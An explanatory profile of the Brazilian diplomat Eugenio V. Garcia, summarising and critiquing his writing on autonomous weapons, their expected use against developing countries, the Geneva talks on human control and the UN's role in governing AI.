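# Eugenio V. Garcia on Artificial Intelligence, International Security and the Global South

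## Who is Eugenio V. Garcia, and what has he written about AI?

Eugenio Vargas Garcia is a Brazilian career diplomat and historian who writes about artificial intelligence and international security from the standpoint of developing countries. He came to the subject around 2018 through his interest in autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. He expects armed forces to try out these weapons in poor countries before using them on one another. He then became interested in the United Nations' role in governing AI and in what the foreign ministries of developing countries should do about new technology in general.

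Much of the writing on military AI concerns the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. Garcia is a serving official of another country and has spent much of his career on UN work. This background explains much of his vocabulary and some of his caution.

### Career

According to the United Nations biography *Eugenio V. Garcia*, he holds a doctorate in the history of international relations from the University of Brasilia and has taught at the Rio Branco Institute, where Brazil trains its diplomats. He was a visiting research associate at Oxford in 1999–2000 and taught at the National Autonomous University of Mexico in 2004–2005, presumably while posted to the embassies in London and Mexico City. He was also posted to the embassy in Asunción. At the foreign ministry in Brasilia, he worked on Asia-Pacific affairs and diplomatic planning, and he advised the minister from 2005 to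 2009.

Garcia was deputy political coordinator of Brazil's team on the UN Security Council, which can authorise the use of force, when the country held an elected seat in 2010 and 2011. Elected members vote, but only the five permanent members have a veto, so he could see closely how far a few strong states can settle matters among themselves. A decade later, in an essay for Beyond the Horizon, a security think tank, he complained of "the domination of the strategic debate by the most armed". His time on the Council may well have shaped this view, though this is conjecture. After his posting in New York, he advised the deputy foreign minister (2014–2015) and then headed the ministry's United Nations Division (2015–2018), where he dealt with the UN from the Brazilian capital.

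His next post was the most important for his writing on AI. In 2018 he became a senior adviser in the office of the President of the UN General Assembly, at first for the 73rd session, which opened that September. He led the team that handled peace and security, humanitarian and legal questions. On 25 September 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Assembly that the great challenges of the time were climate change and the risks of new technology, including the use of AI as a weapon. Garcia has built on that pairing ever since, using it to frame his 2022 article on Brazilian foreign policy and returning to it in *Technology for Whom and for What?* (Garcia, 2025), his longest recent statement on technology and developing countries.

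He left the Assembly post in 2020, and in 2021 he was in Conakry, the capital of Guinea, one of the poorer countries of West Africa. By 2022 he had moved to San Francisco. He signed *A Green-Digital Post-Bicentennial* (Garcia, 2022) as deputy consul general and head of science, technology and innovation at Brazil's consulate there, where he dealt with technology companies, start-ups, investors and universities as a "tech diplomat".

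After San Francisco he went back to Brasilia. *Building the Digital Future*, an interview series that FUNAG, the foreign ministry's foundation, began in 2023, lists him first at the consulate and later in the ministry's Department of Science, Technology, Innovation and Intellectual Property. *EU-Brazil Digital and Technological Cooperation*, the notice of a closed meeting at CEBRI, a Rio de Janeiro think tank, lists him as the department's director. The job involves a lot of coordination. In a May 2025 talk to ABES, a Brazilian software industry association, he said that one of his first problems had been getting the ministry's own departments to work together on digital matters, and then the other ministries and the telecommunications regulator.

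The latest dated record of his post is from June 2026, when Serpro (2026), the federal government's computing company, reported a meeting at which "Ambassador Eugênio Garcia" represented the department. FUNAG had earlier listed him as Minister, which here is a diplomatic rank, not a cabinet post. Participants at the meeting discussed cloud computing under Brazilian control and using the country's 228 diplomatic missions to promote Brazilian public software abroad.

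### The historian's comparisons

Garcia had published seven books on foreign policy, history and international affairs by the time he worked for the General Assembly, and he still argues like a historian. This is clearest in the 2022 article, which he wrote for the bicentenary of Brazil's independence. It divides Brazilian foreign policy into hundred-year phases, drawing on the French historian Fernand Braudel's *longue durée*, the study of slow structural change underlying events. The first phase, from 1822, rested on an economy of slavery and farm exports, and the second, from 1922, on industrialization. The third, now beginning, is to rest on a "green-digital" economy.

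He draws mostly a lesson about arriving late from this past. In 1785 the Portuguese queen Maria I banned factories in Brazil, which was one reason the colony missed the first industrial revolution. Industry grew in the 1920s and 1930s, but primary products still made up 96% of the value of exports in 1961. During the Second World War, Brazil used the great powers' rivalry to win American help for its first big steelworks. The arrangement did not last into peacetime, and Garcia concludes that such manoeuvres bring occasional gains but cannot sustain a long-term strategy. This helps explain why he is wary of advising developing countries to rely on exploiting the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

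Garcia reasons the same way about weapons. In his essay for Beyond the Horizon, he warns that AI could open a military gap as wide as the one that once existed between European powers and their colonies. He also compares AI with nuclear weapons, mainly to point out a difference. Nuclear weapons also divide the world into strong and weak, but they are so destructive that governments hesitate to use them. He expects AI weapons to be tempting to use, because commanders will always find an occasion that seems to justify them.

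The nuclear comparison is more informative than the colonial one because it includes a mechanism. A nuclear weapon's destructiveness restrains its owner, and one can ask whether AI lacks that restraint. The colonial comparison implies that a similar kind of domination may follow if the gap grows that large, but it gives no reason to think the gap will. Garcia is careful about such inferences elsewhere. After describing how the United States displaced Britain as the leading power in Brazil, he tells readers not to draw hasty conclusions about China and the United States, and the same caution applies to his colonial parallel.

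### The terms he uses

*Global South* means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The term is more political than geographical. Garcia acknowledges that these countries differ and don't speak with one voice, but he keeps the term because they share concerns, such as weak infrastructure and exclusion from the groups that make decisions. The countries are also very unequal. He thinks only a few middle-income countries could carry out a full digital strategy without outside help, and Brazil is more likely to be one of them than Guinea.

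An *autonomous weapon* is more than a drone. Geiß and Lahmann (2024), in their *Introduction to Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, sort military systems by how much control a person keeps:

- Direct control: an operator intervenes constantly, on the spot or from a distance.
- Shared control: the machine performs some functions alone. An armed drone may fly and navigate by itself, for instance, but cannot attack until a person acts.
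- Supervisory control: the machine carries out the whole task while an operator watches and can take over.
- Full autonomy: the machine carries out the whole task and no person is involved.

Diplomats are arguing about autonomous weapons, machines that choose and attack targets while a person only watches or with no human supervision. Geiß and Lahmann call these weapons only "the tip of the iceberg". Garcia also uses a much broader term, the *militarization of AI*, which includes cyber operations and software that sifts intelligence and recommends whom to attack or detain.

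*International humanitarian law* limits how the parties to a war may fight, whoever started it. They must distinguish combatants from civilians, and they may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The second rule, proportionality, calls for judgement, because whether destroying a bridge is worth the lives of the people beside it depends on how the bridge is being used at the time. In *AI & Global Governance*, Garcia (2019) doubted that a machine could grasp enough of the context to decide on proportionality for itself, because the decision usually involves a broader political judgement.

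States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. These talks began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts first met in 2017. The group decides by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement. Garcia reported in 2019 that most countries wanted *meaningful human control*, a requirement that people keep real judgement over the use of force, especially the choice of targets. The advanced military powers were wary of severe restrictions.

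The CCW is a *multilateral* forum, where governments negotiate and decide. Groups such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots can press them but have no vote. A *multi-stakeholder* process gives companies, researchers and civil society a recognised role alongside states. In practice the two mix. UN officials consulted companies and civil society over the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation and AI, but the member states adopted it. A poor country has a vote in a multilateral body but may have no AI company or research institute to send to a multi-stakeholder one. Garcia favours broad participation but says states "need to be on board".

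### His writings on AI

Garcia's texts on AI are mostly short, and he has published many of them with think tanks and online outlets. The two in academic publications are the 2025 article, in a special issue of the journal *Global Policy* on tech diplomacy, and the closing chapter of the *Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, a volume of legal and strategic studies published by Edward Elgar. He published three online pieces in 2022 and 2023, between his time in Conakry and his time in Brasilia, and cites all three in the 2025 article. He has also posted papers on SSRN, an online repository for academic work.

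| Year | Text | Where it appeared | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (August) | *AI & Global Governance*: When Autonomous Weapons Meet Diplomacy | United Nations University, Centre for Policy Research | The Geneva talks and the case for human control |
| 2021 | Essay signed from Conakry | Beyond the Horizon | Poor countries as testing ground and target for military AI |
| 2022 | *AI Diplomacy: Five Recommendations to Developing Countries* | Medium | Advice to governments on AI diplomacy |
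| 2022 | *What is Tech Diplomacy? A Very Short Definition* | Beyond the Horizon | A definition of the new field |
| 2022 (Oct.–Dec.) | *A Green-Digital Post-Bicentennial* | *CEBRI-Journal* | Two centuries of Brazilian foreign policy, and a digital one to come |
| 2023 | *AI Risk and Global Order* | *AI Supremacy*, a newsletter | Great-power rivalry as a threat to AI governance |
| 2024 | *The technological leap of AI and the Global South* | *Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence* | AI and the gap between strong and weak states |
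| 2025 (July) | *Technology for Whom and for What?* A Global South View of Tech Diplomacy | *Global Policy* | A tech diplomacy that puts development first |

Garcia's subjects follow his postings fairly closely. He wrote about treaty talks while he worked at the UN, about poor countries as targets while he lived in one, and more about technology companies and development after he moved to San Francisco. He continued to write about military AI, as in the 2024 chapter. In the essays and the 2025 article, he argues from law, history and other people's research, and does not gather his own data.

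### Personal opinion and official position

Article 3 of Brazil's foreign service law, *Lei 11440* (2006), gives diplomats the task of representing the country and protecting its interests abroad. A diplomat who publishes essays therefore has to make clear in what capacity he is writing, and Garcia generally does. A note to the Conakry essay says that the opinions are the author's. The 2022 article opens with a similar footnote, and Geiß and Lahmann state that the views in their handbook are those of the individual authors. The disclaimer on the 2019 essay expressly covers the United Nations University but does not mention Brazil.

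The 2025 article has no such note. In it, Garcia gives his department at the foreign ministry as his affiliation, presents Brazil's 2024 presidency of the G20 as an example to follow, and cites an internal document of the G20's digital economy group. The article is not government policy, but it is closer to the official line than the earlier essays are. On other occasions he speaks for the state directly. The Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research (IAI) listed him on a workshop programme to present innovation diplomacy and "the perspective of the Brazilian government".

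The boundary is not sharp, because he said the same thing as a tech diplomat in an interview and as a ministry official in the 2025 journal article. The interview, *How Eugenio V Garcia is Helping to Co-Create a Better Tech Future*, was published by All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network. It needs care as a source because it gets his gender wrong, and one answer, about designing grant programmes, seems to describe somebody else's job. But most of the other answers match passages of the article almost word for word, including the remark that technology is "too important to be left to technologists alone".

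A personal essay by Garcia is therefore poor evidence of what Brazil wants. For that, one needs Brazil's statements in negotiations. The disclaimer also doesn't free him to write as an outside critic would, because he still has to work with the governments he discusses. He is tactful in the 2019 essay, from his time at the General Assembly. He says that advanced military powers are reluctant to accept limits, but doesn't name any of them. He sets out a moratorium, a ban, a political declaration, a code of conduct and a binding treaty without saying which he would choose. He was blunter in the essay he wrote in Conakry two years later, where he headed one section with an instruction not to delegate life and death decisions to machines.

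## Why does he expect military AI to harm the Global South first?

Garcia expects governments to use force more readily when they can send machines abroad instead of soldiers, because they risk far fewer deaths among their own troops and much less of the political trouble that follows. He thinks this is especially likely against countries that cannot strike back. He addressed developing countries in the title of a paper he posted on SSRN in 2019, *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence: A Wake-Up Call for the Global South*. He made the full case in *Killed by Algorithms*, a 2021 essay he wrote in Conakry for Beyond the Horizon, and returned to the subject in a 2022 SSRN paper, *The Technological Leap of AI and the Global South*, which shares its title with his later handbook chapter.

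### From an arms race to wars in poor countries

Garcia thinks competition between the United States, China and Russia tempts them to neglect law, morality and safety to get faster results. Few developing countries can keep up. Zaidan and Cunha's *Existe um direito do Estado à segurança* (2022) cites his 2022 paper for the view that such countries have little prospect of matching rich countries' spending on AI. Developing countries therefore lack weapons that might deter an attack.

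Before an attack, a commander estimates the danger to his own forces. If machines do the fighting, that danger falls to almost nothing. The attacker then has to consider only civilian deaths on the other side, and has already decided how many of those are acceptable. Garcia infers that leaders will authorise force more easily and put less effort into negotiation.

In 2021 Garcia thought a war between great powers was a distant prospect. He expected special forces to be among the first units to receive AI, and they often work covertly in unstable regions, "outside of traditional rules of engagement". He therefore expected autonomous weapons to appear first in counterinsurgency, urban fighting, civil wars, and proxy wars where outside powers back local forces. These conflicts would be far from the capitals of the states that built the weapons.

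Zaidan and Cunha report two American examples from the 2022 paper: SWORDS, an armed ground robot that the United States tested in Iraq, and Project Maven, software that searches drone footage for possible targets. Both support the idea that armies test new technology abroad, but neither is an autonomous weapon. A soldier operated SWORDS by remote control, and Maven passes its results to human analysts.

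The point about casualties also applies to drones with remote pilots, which the United States flew over Pakistan and Yemen for years. But autonomy removes the need for a trained operator and a working radio link for every aircraft, so an attacker can launch more attacks at once. Garcia noted in 2019 that hundreds of cheap mini-drones carrying explosives could be extremely difficult to stop. In *Strained missions*, a study of small states' diplomats at the Geneva talks, Bhila (2024) says that small states in the Global South lack systems to detect and defend against autonomous weapons.

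Garcia warns that weapons cheap enough to spread could reach insurgents and extremist groups, and poor governments can buy them too. He treats this as an additional danger, but it also undermines his picture of one side fighting with machines and the other with people.

### Algorithmic hegemony

Garcia warns of a military gap as wide as those of the colonial era. He thinks it could lead to *algorithmic hegemony*, his term for lasting domination by the states that have advanced military AI. Human forces might then have little chance against machines. A strong state might not even need to attack, because it could coerce a weaker one that could neither defend itself nor retaliate.

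Garcia's argument about casualties gives a reason to expect more strikes and threats. But colonial rule also depended on officials, garrisons and local allies who stayed for decades, and he doesn't explain how AI would replace them. The colonial comparison is therefore more convincing for coercion from a distance than for one country governing another.

### The argument of benevolence

Supporters of autonomous weapons say these weapons could make war less cruel. They argue that a machine reacts quickly and does not feel fear, fatigue or a desire for revenge, so it might hit fewer civilians than a soldier would. Garcia calls this the *argument of benevolence*. Governments make it too. Zaidan and Cunha quote a paper in which the United States, Britain and five other countries told the Geneva talks that the technology "could be used to improve the protection of civilians".

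The American legal scholars Matthew Waxman and Kenneth Anderson make the best case for this side in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They compare machines with real soldiers, who sometimes panic or take revenge. If machines eventually do better at some tasks, they argue, a ban will lead to civilian deaths that using the machines would have prevented. Waxman and Anderson prefer to develop standards gradually under the existing laws of war. They also object to keeping soldiers in danger so that leaders will hesitate to fight, because this uses soldiers' lives as a means of political pressure. This objection applies directly to Garcia's argument about casualties.

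Garcia's reply is partly technical. Enemies will try to trick the machine into attacking the wrong target, and biased algorithms may mistake innocent people for fighters. In 2021 he thought AI was still a long way from understanding the wider context of a real battle. AI has become far more capable since then, so this is the most dated part of his reply. Deception is a more persistent problem, because an enemy can adapt to each improvement.

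The rest of Garcia's reply would hold even if the machines were accurate. He thinks the moral pain of killing helps restrain war by making it politically harder to wage. He also asks whose risk the machines reduce. Suppose an autonomous weapon halves the civilian deaths in each strike, but its owner carries out three times as many strikes. Civilian deaths would then rise by half. Garcia gives no figures for either effect, so he hasn't shown that total deaths would rise, but we can't conclude from greater precision alone that they would fall. For the same reason, he says, people in the Global South may see the claim that these weapons save lives as an excuse for intervention.

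### Law and the morality of delegation

Garcia's legal case concerns three requirements of international humanitarian law: distinction, proportionality and *military necessity*, which permits only the force needed for a legitimate military purpose. He doubts that machines can meet any of them. He thinks a machine could not distinguish combatants from civilians, and that necessity calls for a political judgement only humans can make. He also cites Article 35 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which the choice of weapons "is not unlimited". The article prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but it does not settle whether a machine may choose the target.

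A defender of these weapons can answer that the law binds the people who plan an attack, so the machine doesn't have to assess proportionality. For example, a commander might send an autonomous weapon against warships in the open sea after judging that no civilians were nearby. This argument is weaker in a town, where people move about and a judgement made at launch may soon be wrong. In 2019 Garcia asked how an operator could recall a weapon if the commander wanted to call off the attack. The difficulty is greatest in urban warfare and counterinsurgency, where he expects autonomous weapons to appear first.

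His moral objection would apply even to a machine that always obeyed the law. He argues that moral decisions belong to the person who faces them and cannot be passed to anyone else. Ethics depends on human values and on dialogue between people, in which a machine has no part. He adds that even if AI became a full moral agent, a person who let it decide would still be handing over a judgement that was theirs to make.

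This last step is too broad. If nobody may delegate a moral decision, then officers may not delegate one to human soldiers either. Yet officers routinely leave decisions about life and death to their subordinates, and an army could not function otherwise. Garcia is more convincing when he says that robots lack compassion and are not moral agents, and that states must not shift their legal responsibility onto them.

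### Libya, Gaza and Ukraine

According to Bhila, researchers believe that the first recorded use of an autonomous weapon was in Libya in 2020. That year, forces allied with the internationally recognised government pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported on the fighting and described weapons including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone that could strike without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone in that fighting.

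Libya fits Garcia's prediction about where the weapons would be used, since it was a developing country in a civil war with foreign backers. It is a weaker fit for his prediction about who would use them, because Turkey is not one of the three great powers in his account and the drones helped the Libyan government's side. In his 2021 essay, Garcia also treats the first use as still to come, although it may already have happened.

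Algorithms generated lists of up to 37,000 targets in Gaza, according to Global Issues' *Killer Robots* (2025). This counts as militarized AI in Garcia's broad sense, but software that proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon if people then decide whether to attack. The case supports his concern for people on the weaker side but not the mechanism he proposes, because Israel was fighting on its own border and lost hundreds of soldiers in the ground war. Iran may better fit his picture of a distant power using AI against a weaker country. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports linking American use of military AI there to serious harm to civilians.

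The war in Ukraine is evidence against Garcia's claim that the most immediate risk did not lie in high-intensity wars between the main powers. It is a high-intensity war in Europe, and Russia, one of the three powers he names, is fighting it with heavy losses. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, gives Ukraine as an example of a battlefield where armies now deploy autonomous weapons, and CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes the country as "a laboratory for robot combat". Both sides have drones, and electronic jamming has been a strong reason to make them more autonomous, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot must finish the attack alone or fail. Garcia expected armies to be tempted to use such weapons against weak enemies, but this pressure comes from fighting a capable one.

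He was therefore right that developing countries would be among the first places where these weapons were used, but wrong to expect large wars to matter less. The testing he feared in developing countries continues during the war in Ukraine. Bhila cites research on operations in Africa and Asia where Russia, China, the United States and France use autonomous drones and other new technology against armed groups.

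### Human control and the Geneva talks

A country that can neither catch up nor deter an attack has to rely largely on law. Zaidan and Cunha credit Garcia with observing that the weakest members of a group have the most reason to demand limits on force. For autonomous weapons, states have sought those limits mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

Many of them want to require *meaningful human control*. A person who approves whatever the machine suggests has little real control. To exercise judgement, people need enough information and time, and the power to stop the attack. States would have to define these requirements in a treaty. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people and strict limits on others.

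In his 2019 essay, Garcia says that an algorithm alone should not make life-and-death decisions, but he does not say how much human involvement would be enough. He finds some hope in the history of chemical weapons. States once used them and later condemned them, which shows that political positions can change.

The CCW works by consensus, which makes change difficult, and many poor countries aren't parties to it. Bhila counts 63 Global South states outside the convention and only one Western state, Andorra. Even the Global South states that have joined may lack specialists. According to Zaidan and Cunha, Garcia wrote in a 2022 paper that many therefore negotiate through blocs such as the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries.

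Developing countries also disagree among themselves about banning autonomous weapons. Zaidan and Cunha cite a 2020 Human Rights Watch survey, taken from Garcia's paper, in which 30 of 97 countries had called for a full ban. They write that all 30 were in the Global South, but the list included Austria and the Holy See. India says existing law is enough and already uses AI to run drone swarms, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*. China supports a ban, but defines the weapons so narrowly that the ban would exclude those likely to appear in battle. Turkey, a NATO member that many also count as a developing country, makes the Kargu-2. When a General Assembly committee voted on its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, Turkey abstained and India voted against. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation expects that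 worsening security could lead other countries of the Global South to seek such weapons.

Brazil's official position on a treaty is clearer than Garcia's. In 2020 its delegation submitted a plan for putting the expert group's agreed principles into practice. Zaidan and Cunha quote the plan's "ultimate goal" as new rules of international humanitarian law "in a legally binding instrument". By 2026 Brazil was one of seven countries leading the push for a treaty, along with Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. In his essays of 2019 and 2021, Garcia shares the concern for human control but does not choose a treaty over the other options.

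Some countries have concluded arms treaties despite opposition from powerful states. Denise Garcia, a professor at Northeastern University, studied these treaties in *Humanitarian security regimes* (2015). She proposes the title's term as a new category for arms rules whose main purpose is to prevent human suffering and protect victims. Her examples include the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, which supporters negotiated outside the usual UN forums. She argues that such treaties can influence even states that refuse to join, because they stigmatize the weapon. Eugenio Garcia's remark about chemical weapons relies on a similar idea, but neither his 2019 essay nor his 2021 essay uses her term.

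Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons kept pursuing one in the CCW. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported that the CCW's 2021 review conference had agreed only to continue discussions. The expert group finished another three years of work in September 2026 with a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which 128 countries accepted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down", though a record number of states now wanted negotiations on binding rules. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reported that the seven-country group proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian diplomat, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next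 two years.

Governments took the decision at the next review conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026. Most wanted a binding treaty, but Russia objected. Because decisions required consensus, the majority had to accept a weaker mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the United States was also reluctant to accept binding limits. Some countries would not accept the word "negotiate", so the 128 parties agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. They left open whether it will be legally binding.

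## What role does he want the United Nations to have in governing AI?

Garcia wants the UN to be the place where governments that distrust one another negotiate common rules for AI, with companies and civil society taking part. He also wants international institutions to give experts from poor countries access to computing power. He does not ask for a world regulator that could inspect laboratories or punish offenders. Without those powers, his plan would be easier for governments to accept but less effective against the most serious dangers.

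Garcia proposes shared computing and a UN forum in the 2025 *Global Policy* article, which returns to two subjects from his earlier work. One is the UN's role in governing AI, the subject of his chapter *Multilateralism and Artificial Intelligence: What Role for the United Nations?* in *The Global Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), edited by Maurizio Tinnirello and published by Taylor & Francis. The other is whether AI governance would survive "a new tech cold war", which he asked in the subtitle of his 2023 newsletter piece, *AI Risk and Global Order*.

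### Agreements among like-minded countries

Garcia thinks agreements among *like-minded* countries are unlikely to become global if they ignore other countries' needs. Diplomats use the term for countries that share a political outlook, and in technology policy it usually means Western democracies and their close partners. Some of the countries left out are powerful, and they may reject all or part of an agreement because they did not help negotiate it.

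He therefore wants good rules that governments have also consented to. A government that helped negotiate the rules has had a chance to remove what it could not accept, and it cannot easily dismiss them as somebody else's law. Its participation may also improve them. For example, rich countries writing safety requirements by themselves might demand tests that only large companies can afford.

There is good evidence that most countries have been absent from AI governance outside the UN. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examined seven non-UN initiatives, from the OECD's 2019 principles to the 2024 Seoul declaration. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific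 group, but none of the 29 in the Western group. Garcia's own country, Brazil, belongs to the G20, whose principles were among the seven, so he is speaking up for countries more excluded than his own.

Rules may still spread to countries that had no part in writing them. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. Garcia partly answers this point by saying that countries agree on some high-level principles but on little about how to carry them out. The G20 text is not binding, and a government gives up almost nothing by endorsing fairness or transparency. His argument is stronger for rules that would make a country give something up, such as limits on what its companies may build.

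Rules can also spread through trade. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the EU's AI Act the first legally binding international regulation of AI. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. Rules spread this way only while the EU is willing to press them, and the London think tank Chatham House describes the EU as moving away from safety and towards competitiveness. Even if the EU did press its rules, Garcia's complaint would still apply, because companies in Nairobi or São Paulo would be following rules on which their governments had no vote.

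Some American commentators want the opposite of what Garcia wants. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, argued in the Washington Examiner that the United States should build bilateral AI alliances with trusted partners and combine access to its market with investment in infrastructure. He thinks few Americans of either party would surrender control of AI to a UN body. Such an alliance might get a poor country a data centre years before a UN negotiation did, but it would tie the country to one side of a rivalry that Garcia wants developing countries to stay out of.

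In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, Adan takes a position between these two. She weighs the arguments for and against inviting such countries to talks that developed countries host, and thinks people underrate the case for inviting them. Garcia goes further. He wants the interests of the Global South on an equal footing with those of the leading powers, which is hard to achieve when those powers set the agenda and decide whom to invite.

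Garcia does not discuss a drawback of seeking wide consent. The more governments have to agree, the less they are likely to agree on, as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons showed. The UN General Assembly avoids this problem by voting, but its resolutions do not bind anyone. It can also adopt a treaty by majority vote, but the treaty binds only the states that join, and the countries with the most advanced AI could stay out.

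### The risks he names, and a "Tech Cold War"

In the 2025 article, Garcia says the risks of technology range "from mass unemployment to the militarization of AI and long-term existential threats". An existential threat is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He does not explain how AI might cause mass unemployment or an existential catastrophe, or estimate how likely either is. He refers readers to Mustafa Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* and to Tinnirello's collection for the general point that AI creates risks. He says only a little more about militarization in this article, though he had written about it at length elsewhere.

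He says much more about exclusion than about catastrophe. He lists biased algorithms, the exploitation of data, low pay for the workers who label it, and software that companies build mainly for English speakers. His proposals deal almost entirely with sharing the benefits of AI, for which the UN would need money and equipment. To prevent a catastrophe, it would have to know what the most advanced American and Chinese laboratories were doing and be able to stop them.

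The exception is his warning about a *Tech Cold War*, in which rivalry between the United States and China divides the world into separate technological blocs. In an endnote he says that such a conflict "gone wrong" could increase AI risks and seriously endanger the global order. He doesn't explain how there, but his other remarks suggest two ways this could happen.

Garcia thinks haste tempts the great powers to neglect safety. In his 2019 essay, he observed that short-term economic incentives were driving civilian AI while military projects sought a decisive advantage over rivals, so commercial and military pressures would both encourage haste. He also warns of a "splinternet", where different parts of the world use different technical standards and cooperate less. Suppose a Chinese laboratory found that a common training method produced dangerous behaviour. In a divided world, it would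 have fewer contacts through which to warn an American laboratory, and the Americans would have more reason to suspect a trick. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence proposed a UN forum where governments could, among other things, voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes an agreement both urgent and hard to reach. According to Chatham House, it has brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill, and people who call for a slowdown regularly hear that the other side would not slow down. Both governments might prefer that neither rushed. But each would have to trust the other to keep its promise, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

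Garcia replies that predictable rules are in everyone's interest. That is true if everyone follows them, but he doesn't say how one state would find out that another was cheating, which is the largest gap in his case. He concedes much of the objection, writing of "a crisis of confidence in international institutions" and admitting that the scramble for technology has not helped countries overcome their differences. He also insists that a Tech Cold War is not inevitable.

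*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) lends him some support on this last point. The paper reviews the academic and policy literature and attributes the cold-war framing largely to *securitisation*, the treatment of AI as a matter of national security because it has military as well as civilian uses. It also identifies numerous ways to challenge the framing. If officials helped to create the framing, they could in principle drop it. Meanwhile, both governments act on it, and a country that rejects it still faces the export controls.

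### Shared computers and peaceful uses

Garcia is most concrete about access to equipment. He suggests that global governance initiatives could make research facilities available to developing countries, including cloud services or supercomputers "under multilateral jurisdiction". A partnership between governments and companies could let experts from those countries use them. He wants future international institutions to run programmes for the peaceful uses of AI, help poor countries use the technology, and support research that those countries own. He also proposes joint research and open access to results.

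The phrase "peaceful uses" comes from nuclear diplomacy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. States without nuclear weapons accept inspection partly in return for the help. Garcia adopts the assistance from this model but not the inspections. Others have looked to the IAEA as a model for controlling AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), three of OpenAI's founders called in 2023 for something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and António Guterres soon supported the idea.

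A supercomputer that can help a ministry forecast crop failures can also help an army pick targets, so somebody would have to check how it was used. Garcia doesn't say who would do this or what would happen to a government that broke the terms. This omission could matter even for his own aims, because he fears the militarization of AI.

He also leaves the practical arrangements open. A computer under multilateral jurisdiction would still have to be located in some country, use its electricity and run on chips that very few companies can make. The host could cut off the power, and the United States could refuse to license the chips. Someone would also have to ration computing time, because a hundred countries might want to use the machine at once. Garcia does not say who would pay. The UN's advisory body proposed a global fund for AI, but in the Global Digital Compact governments only asked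 the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing.

Taylor and Tan, in *AI Multilateralism*, offer a more detailed plan for a similar idea. They want countries to build, own and govern AI infrastructure together, including computing power, data and models. They propose pilot projects in green energy trade, the valuation of nature and monitoring for biological threats, and they set out a 36-month path. Their plan starts with a small coalition of middle powers and public-interest partners, which would make it easier to launch than a UN scheme but would at first leave out most of the countries Garcia is worried about. He might accept that as a beginning, since he advises developing countries to start with small projects and build on what works.

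### One agency or several bodies

Nabil (2023), in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that the UN should update its existing bodies instead of creating a single global AI agency, which is what critics of a UN role often have in mind. AI raises different problems in different fields, and Nabil doubts that one organisation could deal with them all effectively. A health agency, for instance, already knows how to judge medical devices and would know more about diagnostic software than a new office of AI specialists.

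Garcia writes of future "institutions" in the plural and does not call for one agency to take over. He worries about fragmentation. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence found the same problem inside the UN, where many organisations deal with some part of AI and none covers the whole. The body proposed a small AI office close to the Secretary-General to connect their work.

In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment expected the world to end up with a *regime complex*, meaning several overlapping institutions without one at the top. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends expanding such a distributed system and opening the bodies that write technical standards to more participants from low- and middle-income countries. Broader participation in those bodies would address part of Garcia's complaint without a new UN forum.

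But taking part in a network requires a lot of staff. A large foreign ministry can send separate teams to a standards committee, a safety summit and a trade negotiation. Many small states lack specialists even for the weapons talks in Geneva, so a single forum where all members have a seat may be the only one they have the staff to follow closely. Garcia doesn't make this point explicitly, but it is probably the best reason for a developing country to prefer the UN.

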